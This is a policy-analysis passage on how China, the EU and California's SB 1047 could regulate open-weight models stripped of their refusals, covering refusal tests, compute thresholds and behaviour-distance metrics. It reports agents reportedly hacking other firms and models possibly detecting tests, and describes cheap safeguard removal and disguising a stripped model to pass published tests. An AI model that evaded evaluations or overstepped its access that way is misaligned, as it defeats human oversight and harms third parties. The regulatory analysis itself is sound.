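With 300 questions and a 95 percent pass mark, a model must refuse at least 285 and may answer at most 15. The result depends partly on which questions the company draws. Suppose a model would refuse 93 percent of all possible questions of this kind. It would answer 21 out of 300 on average, which is more than the limit, but in some samples it would answer 15 or fewer and pass. If each question is drawn independently from a very large supply, the binomial formula gives the chance of passing.

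| True refusal rate | Average number answered out of 300 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | less than 1% |
| 93% | 21 | about 10% |
| 95% | 15 | about 57% |
| 97% | 9 | about 98% |

The test is reliable only for models well away from the pass mark. A model exactly on the mark fails more than four times in ten. If the score decided whether a model was legal, two companies with identical models could get opposite verdicts.

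The size of the bank also matters. If it holds only 500 questions and the model either always refuses or always answers a given question, a sample of 300 covers most of the bank, so luck matters less. For a model that refuses 93 percent of the bank, the chance of passing then falls to about 3 percent.

More questions would solve most of this problem. With 3,000 questions drawn from a large supply, a model with a true rate of 93 percent would almost never pass. But under the 2025 standard, people check the refusals by hand, so ten times as many questions would mean ten times as much reading. Companies could also exploit repeated attempts, since neither Chinese text limits how often they may draw a new sample. With a 10 percent chance of passing each time, a company would have a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once in seven attempts.

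Sampling error would matter little in catching most stripped models, because they refuse far less than 95 percent of the questions. At the average rates that Sokhansanj measured, a modified model would answer about 240 of the 300 questions and an unmodified one about 58, so both would fail. Sokhansanj used different questions, so the exact numbers would not carry over to a Chinese test. But a law that defined an uncensored model as one that refuses less than 95 percent of dangerous requests would probably cover many ordinary models. A lower cut-off, perhaps 50 percent, would cover fewer of them, but it would also miss a model whose refusals were only partly removed.

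### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Sample size is not the only source of error, since two people can disagree about whether the same answer is a refusal. A chatbot may decline and then give general information, answer half the question, or warn about the danger and supply the content anyway, as some did in Hadley's terrorism benchmark.

Such answers could easily determine whether a model passes a Chinese test. If a model clearly refuses 280 questions, clearly answers 10 and gives mixed replies to another 10, it passes with 96.7 percent if the mixed replies count as refusals and fails with 93.3 percent if they don't.

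False answers raise a similar problem. *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a PNAS Nexus study which found that Chinese models were more likely than others to refuse political questions or answer them inaccurately. An inaccurate answer may keep information from a user as effectively as a refusal does, but a count of refusals would miss it. Such a count would also miss a model that protects against misuse by confidently giving a weapon recipe that doesn't work.

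There is some evidence that a written scoring rule removes most disagreement about how to score answers, since GPT-5 almost always agreed with Sokhansanj's own reading of them. But this compares GPT-5 with only one person on one set of questions, which may have produced few borderline answers. The Standardization Administration of China's standard requires companies to write down how they will identify risky content, but not how they will identify refusals. A statute could do better by counting an answer as compliance only if it gave real help with the forbidden task. However, the examiner would then need to know enough about weapons or hacking to judge whether the answer helped, and the test would measure the model's ability as well as its willingness.

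### Language and wording

The score depends as much on the choice of questions as on the scoring rule. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (July 2026) reported on a study in which the Meta Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about speech, put seven kinds of political request to ten commercial models. Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. Claude's refusal rate on this request would therefore have been 0% if an examiner had used only the first two leaders and 100% with only the other three.

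The language of a question can also affect a chatbot's answer. ABC News describes university researchers who asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English it replied that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that the answer depends on the definition of democracy. Neither answer was a refusal, but the difference in content shows why results in one language are a poor guide to results in another. Even within one language, the stated reason for a request can affect the response, as it did in Hadley's benchmark.

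An examiner can reduce these effects by asking each question in several forms and languages. The 2025 standard partly does this by requiring the question banks to cover every language the service supports, but it combines the results into one score. If 30 of the 300 questions were in a minority language and the model answered half of them, it would still pass as long as it refused everything else. A separate score for each language would reveal the lower refusal rate but require a larger test.

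### Training to the test

Under the Chinese rules, each company writes its own test questions. The Standardization Administration of China suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a sensible way to make a chatbot safer, but if a company trains and tests on the same questions, a high score may show only that the model has learned to refuse those questions. It may still answer the same requests in different words. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because 95 percent on one company's easy questions may mean less than 90 percent on another's hard ones.

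Under the rules, companies should update their bank of must-refuse questions at least once a month. New questions help against memorisation, but they help less when the company being tested writes them. A regulator could keep its own secret bank and change it regularly. Companies would then object, with some reason, that they could not check in advance whether a model was legal or challenge a mistaken result. As a compromise, the regulator could publish the subjects, the scoring rule and old questions, keep the current questions secret, and show a company that appealed the questions its model had failed.

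Keeping the test questions secret would be more important in a law aimed at stripped models. If the questions were published, someone could disguise a stripped model by training it to refuse them while leaving it willing to answer everything else.

A model might also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, even if it was not trained on the questions. Three hundred blunt requests in a row, most of them about forbidden subjects, do not much resemble an ordinary conversation. The 2025 standard requires companies to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, but the refusal test does not check whether the model has detected the test. Examiners could mix the questions into realistic conversations and use ordinary accounts. They could also compare the test results with the model's responses to real users. The standard's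 separate monitoring rules make this possible for a hosted service, but there may be no record of real use for downloaded weights.

### Downloadable weights and modified copies

China's rules work best for a service with a known operator. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, calls them "unusually well developed" for generative AI hosted in China. The regulator can demand a new test, question the people who signed the report, or refuse permission to operate.

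The rules fit a file of weights much less well. Anyone who puts a modified model behind a public chatbot in China is a service provider, even if someone else trained the original, and should have to meet the same standard. But someone who uploads a stripped copy for others to download provides neither a chat page nor a programmable interface, the two forms listed in the definition of a provider. The list ends with "etc.", so an official might try to stretch it to cover the upload. A person who runs a copy privately offers no service to the public and seems to fall outside the definition.

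In 2024, TC260 partly addressed modified copies by requiring companies that built services on someone else's foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to use one filed with the regulator. The document did not specify whether a stripped copy of a filed model still counted as that model, and the 2025 standard omits the requirement. The 2025 standard does have a section on models that run on a user's own device. The provider must activate the service through official channels, screen the output for keywords, keep safety logs and send updates when the device is online. These rules could cover an assistant built into a phone, but someone who downloads only the model's weights gets none of these safeguards.

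Chinese officials have paid more attention to open models since then, although mostly in documents without legal force. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. Its preface notes that small, efficient open models have greatly lowered the barrier to deploying AI, according to China Daily. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warns that flaws in an open model can spread to the versions others build from it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".

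The framework's remedy is much weaker than its warning. It recommends only that the assessment of how security flaws spread from open models "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. It sets no refusal rate for a modified copy and does not define a malicious model. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. TC260 followed the framework with version 3.0 in September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI. A revision of China's Cybersecurity Law added a passage on AI, but Concordia AI judged that it created no new binding obligations for developers.

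China's government has reasons to leave open models fairly free. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that publishing weights helps China make up for a shortage of computing power and lets its government, banks and armed forces run models without depending on a foreign company. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to "encourage open-source". Webster points out that Xi also called for security and control in that speech, and thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance these with openness. He doubts that officials worry much about dissidents using open models, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need to reach people.

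Chinese scholars have proposed stricter rules for the most capable models. At a court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers of basic models would file with a regulator, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models bearing on national security would generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the release of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Both proposals would classify a model mainly by what it can do, not by how often it refuses. These were still proposals in August, though Cheung and Wang report that the Ministry of Commerce had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. By October, China had introduced AI export controls, which Concordia AI described as "not the end of open weight".

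Rules of this kind would apply to the original developer before release. They could keep some dangerous models from becoming public but would do little about a permitted model that somebody later strips of its safeguards. Cheung and Wang observe that once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went.

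## The EU's compute rule for modified models, and a proposal to measure changed behaviour

Under European Union rules, a modified AI model counts as a new model, for which the modifier is legally responsible, if the modifier used enough computing power compared with the original developer. The rule depends on how the model was made and doesn't require anyone to test its answers, so it avoids the disputes over wording and scoring that affect China's refusal test. But removing a large model's safeguards takes so little computing power that the rule's threshold is millions of times too high to catch it.

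The rule interprets the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its provider is whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

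Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but there is no test for when this has happened. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

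Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a difference is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A modification meets the threshold if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

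Modifiers often don't know the original figure, because many developers do not publish it. If they can't estimate it either, a fixed number takes its place. For an original with systemic risk, the line is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For any other general-purpose model it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². (The Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose once its training compute exceeds 10²³.)

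The Commission chose a fraction because changing a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data, so a fraction treats large and small models alike. The Commission expects anyone who exceeds the threshold to have used a lot of new data and changed the model significantly. It also admits that few modifications currently reach it, and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

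Modifiers who cross the compute threshold usually have lighter obligations than an original developer. Their documentation need only describe the modification, and their copyright policy and data summary need only cover the data they added. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive burden. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also meet the systemic-risk duties for the new version and notify the Commission within two weeks.

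Below the systemic-risk level, these duties would do little about a stripped model even if its maker exceeded the compute threshold, because none of them would require the model to refuse anything. A provider who publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to write the technical documentation, only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Someone who had removed the refusals by activation editing might have no new training data to summarise.

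### Ten minutes on one chip

The Commission gives a formula for estimating compute from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the number of operations per second that a chip can perform at its peak, and U is the share of that peak it achieves in practice. In a worked example, the Commission takes the peak of an H100, a chip that many developers use for training, as 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent of that peak, ten minutes on one chip comes to

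1 × 600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The Financial Times took less than ten minutes to strip Llama 3.3 of its safeguards. If training the original model took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is 14 million times what the chip can do in ten minutes. The chip would need about 267 years to reach it. These figures assume the chip runs at 40 percent of its peak speed. The Commission's own examples assume 50 percent, which reduces the ratio to 11 million.

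Fine-tuning can take longer, but not by enough to matter. The 2023 example that Hadley cites cost less than $200, which pays for at most 100 hours on a chip that rents for $2 an hour.

| Modification | Operations used | Training compute of the original | The line | How far below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes on one chip | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 14 million times |
| Ten minutes on one chip | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | 140,000 times |
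| 100 hours on one chip | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 23,000 times |

Lowering the compute threshold would not single out stripped models, because ordinary fine-tuning can use as much compute as stripping. For many large language models, the Commission offers the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the training compute, P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on ten million tokens of its own contracts. This takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, twice as many as ten minutes of stripping, so any fixed threshold low enough to cover the stripped model would also cover the law firm's.

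Merged models are a possible exception. When somebody combines the weights of two models, the Commission wants the merged model's total to include the compute used to produce those weights. If the same approach applied to modifications, a merge could exceed the threshold without any new training, and some of the 547 uncensored merges that 10a Labs found might do so. The guidelines do not settle whether it applies, and a harmless merge would exceed the threshold just as easily.

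Compliance with the rule is also hard to verify. A file of weights contains no record of the compute that went into it, so the Commission depends on the modifier's own estimate, for which it allows a 30 percent margin of error. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three campaign groups, supported by members of the European Parliament and AI researchers, ask the EU to develop ways to check companies' claims about compute. Better checks would help with large modifications, but someone who strips a model of its safeguards can report the compute honestly and still be far below the threshold.

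### Whether "systemic risk" covers a stripped model

The compute figure is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission accepts that it will always have to assess individual cases. Stripping a model mostly preserves its generality and capabilities. But the Act defines systemic risk partly by foreseeable harm to public health, safety and security, and a model that can help with a serious cyberattack is more likely to cause such harm once it stops refusing. On this reading, a person who strips such a model becomes its provider, even if the work takes only ten minutes.

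The FAQ supports a narrower reading. It states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the one circumstance it specifies is using more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on this could reasonably complain if the Commission later fined it for a change in risk alone.

The company could also argue that removing safeguards does not add to a model's systemic risk. It could cite the Commission's view that a highly capable model poses systemic risks even with safeguards, so a developer cannot use them to escape the systemic-risk category. The Commission could answer that the Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risk, which would be pointless if safeguards made no difference to its size. The Commission's answer seems stronger, since a model can become much more dangerous while staying in the same legal category. But the guidelines do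 not address the removal of refusals, and a court might be reluctant to interpret that omission against a defendant.

Even if the Commission won, the argument would apply to few stripped models, mainly copies of the largest open-weight models. These may include the version of GLM-5.3 that Abliteration sells. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to rise as models improve. Most stripped models that run on a laptop fall well short of it.

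A company in that position would have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of a product that customers choose mainly because it lacks a safeguard. The Commission could make it withdraw the model from the market, or fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to providers outside the EU who place models on the EU market, so a Californian company with European customers would be covered.

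Hobbyists may fall outside the Act, because placing a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A company that gives away a stripped model to attract customers is probably covered. The Commission could not treat Hugging Face as the provider of a hobbyist's model, because under the guidelines the provider is the person who develops and uploads the model, not the site that hosts it.

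### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other people's models. Someone who knew of a stripped model could presumably use them, but the office would still have to decide that whoever stripped it was a provider.

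The best-known inquiries concern original developers, so they do not raise the question of when a modifier becomes a provider. In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such incidents. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how they had changed their safety practices. These inquiries will show how the Commission uses its powers.

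The one-third rule appears to be unchanged. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists postponed rules for high-risk systems and a ban on certain image tools among the changes, but no change to the treatment of modified models. A month earlier, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), still cited the July 2025 guidelines on this point. The Commission has left itself free to change its approach as technology and the market develop.

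### Comparing what two models can do

The Commission uses compute as a proxy for how much a model has changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. They ask how far a modified model's behaviour must differ from the original's before the law should treat the two as distinct models. They belonged to a pool of experts that also advised on the guidelines, but the study does not represent the Commission's position.

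Their preferred method gives each model a capability profile, which is a list of scores for its level of ability in four broad cognitive domains. An examiner takes the difference between the two models in each domain, ignores whether it is a gain or a loss, and adds up the results:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

Here C₁ to C₄ are the original's scores and C₁′ to C₄′ are the modified model's. Mathematicians call the total the L1 distance. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer it to measures such as the largest single difference because it adds up over successive changes. If one modification raises the first score by 0.3 and a later one raises the second by 0.4, the distance from the original is 0.7, whereas the largest single difference is only 0.4. A modifier therefore can't hide a broad change by spreading it over several abilities. (The distances do not add up in this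 way if a later modification reverses an earlier one.)

The method works poorly for stripped models, as an example with invented scores shows. Someone has removed the refusals from one copy of a model, and a company has fine-tuned another copy to write up medical notes.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Distance from original | Dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
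| Original | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 90% |
| Stripped copy | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Medical copy | 3.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 88% |

With any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, the medical copy would count as a new model and the stripped copy would not. The example is close to a real case, in which Anthropic's researchers stripped a copy of GLM-5.3 and the copy lost most of its refusals but no significant ability.

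Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's "propensities (and hence risk)" may change while its capabilities stay the same. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing dangerous requests. The researchers suggest that a propensity profile could supplement the capability profile, but leave this to future work.

They also set no thresholds for this or any other method. They consider the choice a matter of policy and say it would require data they did not have on how many modified models each threshold would cover. The Commission would have to set thresholds before it could apply the method.

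### Comparing answers one by one

The study's other direct method compares how two models answer the same questions. It uses a score called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, or CAPA, which a different group of researchers introduced in 2025. Both models take a multiple-choice test, and the examiner records the probability that each assigns to every option. The score is

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

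To find the observed agreement, the examiner multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds up the products for each question and averages the totals over all questions. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and every question has k options, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1).

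A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and −1 means perfect disagreement. Without the adjustment for chance, two accurate models would look similar only because both often choose the correct answer.

Suppose an original model and its stripped copy each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and choose the same option on 98. If each choice is given a probability of 1 for simplicity, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3, or about 0.653. CAPA is then (0.98 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.94, and the examiner would conclude that little had changed.

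The result is very different if the test consists of 100 dangerous requests with two options, "refuse" and "help", and refusing counts as correct. Suppose the original refuses 90 requests and the copy refuses only three of those 90. The models agree on 13 requests, three that both refuse and ten that both help with. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.124, so CAPA is (0.13 − 0.124) / (1 − 0.124), or about 0.01. By this measure, the copy is hardly more like the original than an unrelated model would be.

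CAPA could therefore detect stripping if a regulator chose suitable questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues allow for small tests on subjects of particular concern but still favour capability profiles. They argue that a narrow test does not represent a model's overall behaviour and that covering everything with such tests would be impractical. Their argument is good for identifying new general-purpose models but weaker for finding models that have lost a single safeguard.

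CAPA has other limits as evidence of stripping. The score is the same whichever model comes first, so a copy trained to refuse more could score as low as one that refuses less. An examiner would have to check the direction of the change separately. A model may also choose "refuse" in a multiple-choice test and then help when a user asks for the same thing in ordinary words. CAPA has a version for questions without fixed options, but its inventors had not tested it.

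Like Hurtado's audit, CAPA and the capability profile require a reference model, so someone who modifies a model can obstruct them by hiding which model it came from.

### Cheaper signs of change

Full testing takes time and money, so the study also considers proxies that describe the modification instead of the resulting model. These include the modification's cost, the compute used, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the change, such as how many weights it affected. The Commission's one-third rule is a proxy based on compute.

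A proxy is of little use until someone has shown that it predicts a change in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect this to be difficult because some techniques change a model far more efficiently than others. They point out that removing a skill or knowledge from a model is much easier than adding it. If refusals are also easier to remove than to add, as the low cost of stripping them suggests, a single compute threshold for every kind of change will always be too high for removals or too low for additions.

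The study proposes experiments to test which proxies work. Researchers would apply one technique at various strengths to several models and measure the capability distance each time. If a proxy predicted the distance well, a regulator could set a threshold for the proxy and skip the full tests. But these experiments would not produce a useful threshold for stripping, because the capability distance would stay near zero no matter how thoroughly someone removed the refusals. Researchers would also need to measure refusals.

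The study classes activation editing, which steers a model through its internal signals, as leaving the underlying model unmodified. Writing a similar edit permanently into the weights would presumably count as a modification. Two people could then produce almost identical behaviour, but only one would have modified a model in the study's sense. A law that adopted this distinction would have a loophole for services that apply the edit each time the model runs.

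### Ways to repair the rule

The most direct fix would be to count refusals and treat a modifier as a provider if the new version refused far fewer dangerous requests than the reference model. This would be fairer than China's fixed pass mark in one respect, since people who fine-tuned a model that had never refused much would not be held responsible for its low score. It would still share the Chinese test's problems with choosing the questions and defining a refusal.

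In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg suggest a hybrid test that keeps a compute threshold but adds an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases risks. Someone who spent ten minutes changing a model could then become a provider if the effects were serious enough. The test would be less predictable than a compute threshold alone, because modifiers would have to judge the risk themselves and the Commission might disagree.

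EU product law already contains a similar idea. CERRE explains that under the Commission's Blue Guide to product rules, one condition for treating a modified product as new is that the hazard has changed in nature or the level of risk has increased. The 2025 guidelines on AI models cite the Blue Guide, but quote only a passage about changes to a product's performance, purpose or type. The condition about risk suits stripped models better because it does not depend on how much work the modification took.

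CERRE's own proposals mainly concern high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as recruitment or medicine. It wants the AI Office to publish a list of the kinds of change that may alter a system's risk, including replacing guardrails and changing safety thresholds. Such a list would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A high-risk system has usually gone through a formal assessment before sale, so examiners can later compare the modified system with the one assessed. A general-purpose model has no equivalent assessment for an intended purpose, so the Commission would first have to decide which of the original model's refusals mattered.

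### The case for leaving fine-tuners alone

All these repairs would create work for people with no interest in removing safeguards. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, so every company that adapted a model would have to test it to be sure that the company did not count as a provider. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung argue that downstream developers are so numerous and varied that regulating them directly could be impractical and could stifle innovation. But they accept that a modifier can compromise a model's safety features and so defeat rules aimed at the original developer. They expect that original developers will need to deal with this risk, and that direct rules for modifiers may be justified where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

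10a Labs' count supports their concern. The 12,360 uncensored repositories it found make up about 0.4 percent of the models on Hugging Face. If everyone who modifies a model had to file a safety report, almost all the reports would be about harmless models, and the people who deliberately strip out safeguards would be the least likely to file.

CERRE makes a similar argument about AI systems. It warns against defining a substantial modification so broadly that companies stop improving their products for fear of new obligations, and wants routine updates to stay outside the rules. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, though the author takes sole responsibility for it. The paper also suggests that the AI Office could periodically reassess the combined effect of small updates, which can add up to a large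 change. This would help with gradual change, but a single small modification is enough to strip a model's safeguards.

The burden would be much lighter if a refusal test applied only to modified versions of models with systemic risk. There are far fewer of these, and many of their modifiers are likely to be companies with the hardware to run them. The Commission could provide a short standard test and tell modifiers the original model's score. The rule would not cover small safety-stripped models, but the AI Act places few duties on small models anyway.

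### What the original developer must do

If the modifier is not a provider, the Act's duties stay with the original developer. The Commission chose the one-third rule partly because the original developer "cannot reasonably foresee" how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. Stripping is easy to foresee because it can happen within hours of a release, so a developer of a model with systemic risk should include stripped copies in its risk assessment before it publishes the weights.

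The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it promise safeguards that can withstand deliberate attacks, including fine-tuning, and must take account of how they plan to release the model. Refusal training that is adequate for a closed service may therefore not be enough for a model whose weights anyone can change. The Code suggests, among other measures, keeping the weights private at first and widening access in stages. The duty to secure the weights against theft ends once the developer has published them.

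The Code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission, developers who don't follow it must show by other means that they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information. A free and open-source licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from these duties. If a model does not pose systemic risk, its developer can publish it with no refusal training and still meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

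The Code does not specify how much time, money or skill it should take to remove a safeguard. If the Commission demanded refusals that survive determined fine-tuning, few developers could publish the weights of their most capable models. If it accepted ordinary refusal training, the promise of robustness would offer little protection for an open-weight model. A developer could also argue that stripped copies of its model are not capable enough to do serious harm. The Commission would then have to test what the model can do without its refusals.

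## California's vetoed bill and the federal drafts of 2026

A legislator can avoid defining a stripped model by making the original developer responsible for every modified copy. California's legislature tried this with Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. Under the bill, an official would have needed to show only which model a copy came from, without counting its refusals or measuring how far its behaviour had changed. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

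### "Covered model derivatives"

The bill applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It used the term "covered model derivative" for four kinds of copy:

1. an unmodified copy of a covered model
2. a copy that somebody has modified after training by a method other than fine-tuning
3. a copy that somebody has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations
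4. a copy that somebody has combined with other software.

The first kind includes a file that someone downloads and uploads to another site. The second, which has no compute limit, would include a model whose refusals someone has removed by editing its weights directly. The third covers removal by fine-tuning, and the fourth covers a stripped model built into a hacking program or placed behind a company's own filter. The bill also listed the removal of safeguards against hazardous misuse as an example of a post-training modification, so a developer could hardly have argued that stripped copies were outside the definition.

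The compute cut-off in the third category is 30 percent of the smallest covered model's training compute, close to the EU's one third. Ten minutes on one chip uses about one 125-millionth of that cut-off. Someone who stripped a model with so little compute would not become its provider under the EU's rules, whereas California's bill would still have counted the stripped copy as the original developer's. Under the bill, only someone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have made a new covered model and become responsible for it.

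Responsibility for a merged model would have been harder to assign. If somebody had blended the weights of two covered models from different companies, the result would have been a modified copy of both, and each company could have blamed the other's model.

### What the developer owed for a copy

The bill limited developers' responsibility for derivatives to "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer had to take reasonable care to put in safeguards to prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling such harm. It also had to take reasonable care that people could trace a derivative's actions back to it, and it could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause critical harm.

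The duty to be able to shut a model down was narrower. It covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company would not have broken the law by failing to recall weights people had already downloaded.

For an open-weight model, a court would have looked at what the developer could foresee on the day of release. Stripping was already cheap and well known in 2024, so a developer would have struggled to defend ordinary refusal training as reasonable care if the model could help someone kill thousands of people once it stopped refusing. If the model was too weak to help, even complete removal of its refusals would not have made the release unreasonable. Applying the derivative rule would therefore have required finding out what the original model could do without its safeguards, but not defining a stripped model.

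An early version of the bill made this more explicit. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "limited duty exemption" that freed developers from further obligations if they determined that their model could not cause massive harm and submitted their reasoning to a new state office. The post predicts that the exemption would matter a great deal, because the first models above the compute threshold probably wouldn't be dangerous. Wiener later replaced the exemption with the duty of reasonable care.

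### The objections from open-model developers

In June 2024, when the proposed cut-off was still 25 percent of the original model's compute, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) set out a detailed case against the bill. Jeremy Howard co-founded the AI lab Answer.AI and helped invent the method of training a general language model and then fine-tuning it. He pointed out that developers usually spend more than 99 percent of their compute on the general model. Almost no fine-tuning would therefore reach the cut-off, so the original developer would be responsible for nearly every version anyone made.

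Howard's example was a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2 whose fine-tuning took about 0.03 percent of the original's training time. In the original's answers, Taiwan had never been a country and the detention camps in Xinjiang were a lie. The new version's answers described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed status and described the detention of an estimated one million or more Uyghurs. Howard argued that the developer of the first model would be responsible for the second, although the two behaved quite differently and many people would consider the change an improvement.

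The example is good evidence of how little control a developer has over later versions, but it is weaker as an objection to the bill. The bill would not have made Alibaba responsible for an opinion about Taiwan, and Qwen 2 was too small to be a covered model. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest well-known open-weight model of that summer, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train by Meta's own figure, well under half the threshold. The open-model developers were mainly objecting to how the bill would affect their next models.

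The objection was serious for those models because, as Howard noted, there is no technical way to stop people from fine-tuning a model once its weights are public. A developer who could be penalised for an unreasonable risk, but could do little to reduce it after release, might decide not to publish the model. Howard thought a version of the law that actually covered large models would "entirely block" the development of large open ones.

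Howard also found a possible loophole. The bill defined an AI model partly by its ability to influence physical or virtual environments, but a base model (the general model before fine-tuning) only predicts missing words. If base models were not covered, their derivatives might not be covered either, because the fine-tuning would use too little compute to count by itself. A legislative committee later told Howard that the problem came from an error in the definition, which was meant for whole systems. Such details matter greatly in a rule based on descent, because a definition that excludes an original model can also exclude its derivatives.

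Wiener and other supporters answered that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee of safety. They said the shutdown duty applied only while the developer controlled the model, the cost threshold spared start-ups and universities, and people harmed by a negligent developer could already sue under existing law. These replies addressed the fear that one hobbyist's misuse would ruin a company. They did not specify how resistant to stripping an open-weight model had to be for its developer's care to count as reasonable, and in 2024 nobody could have given a confident figure.

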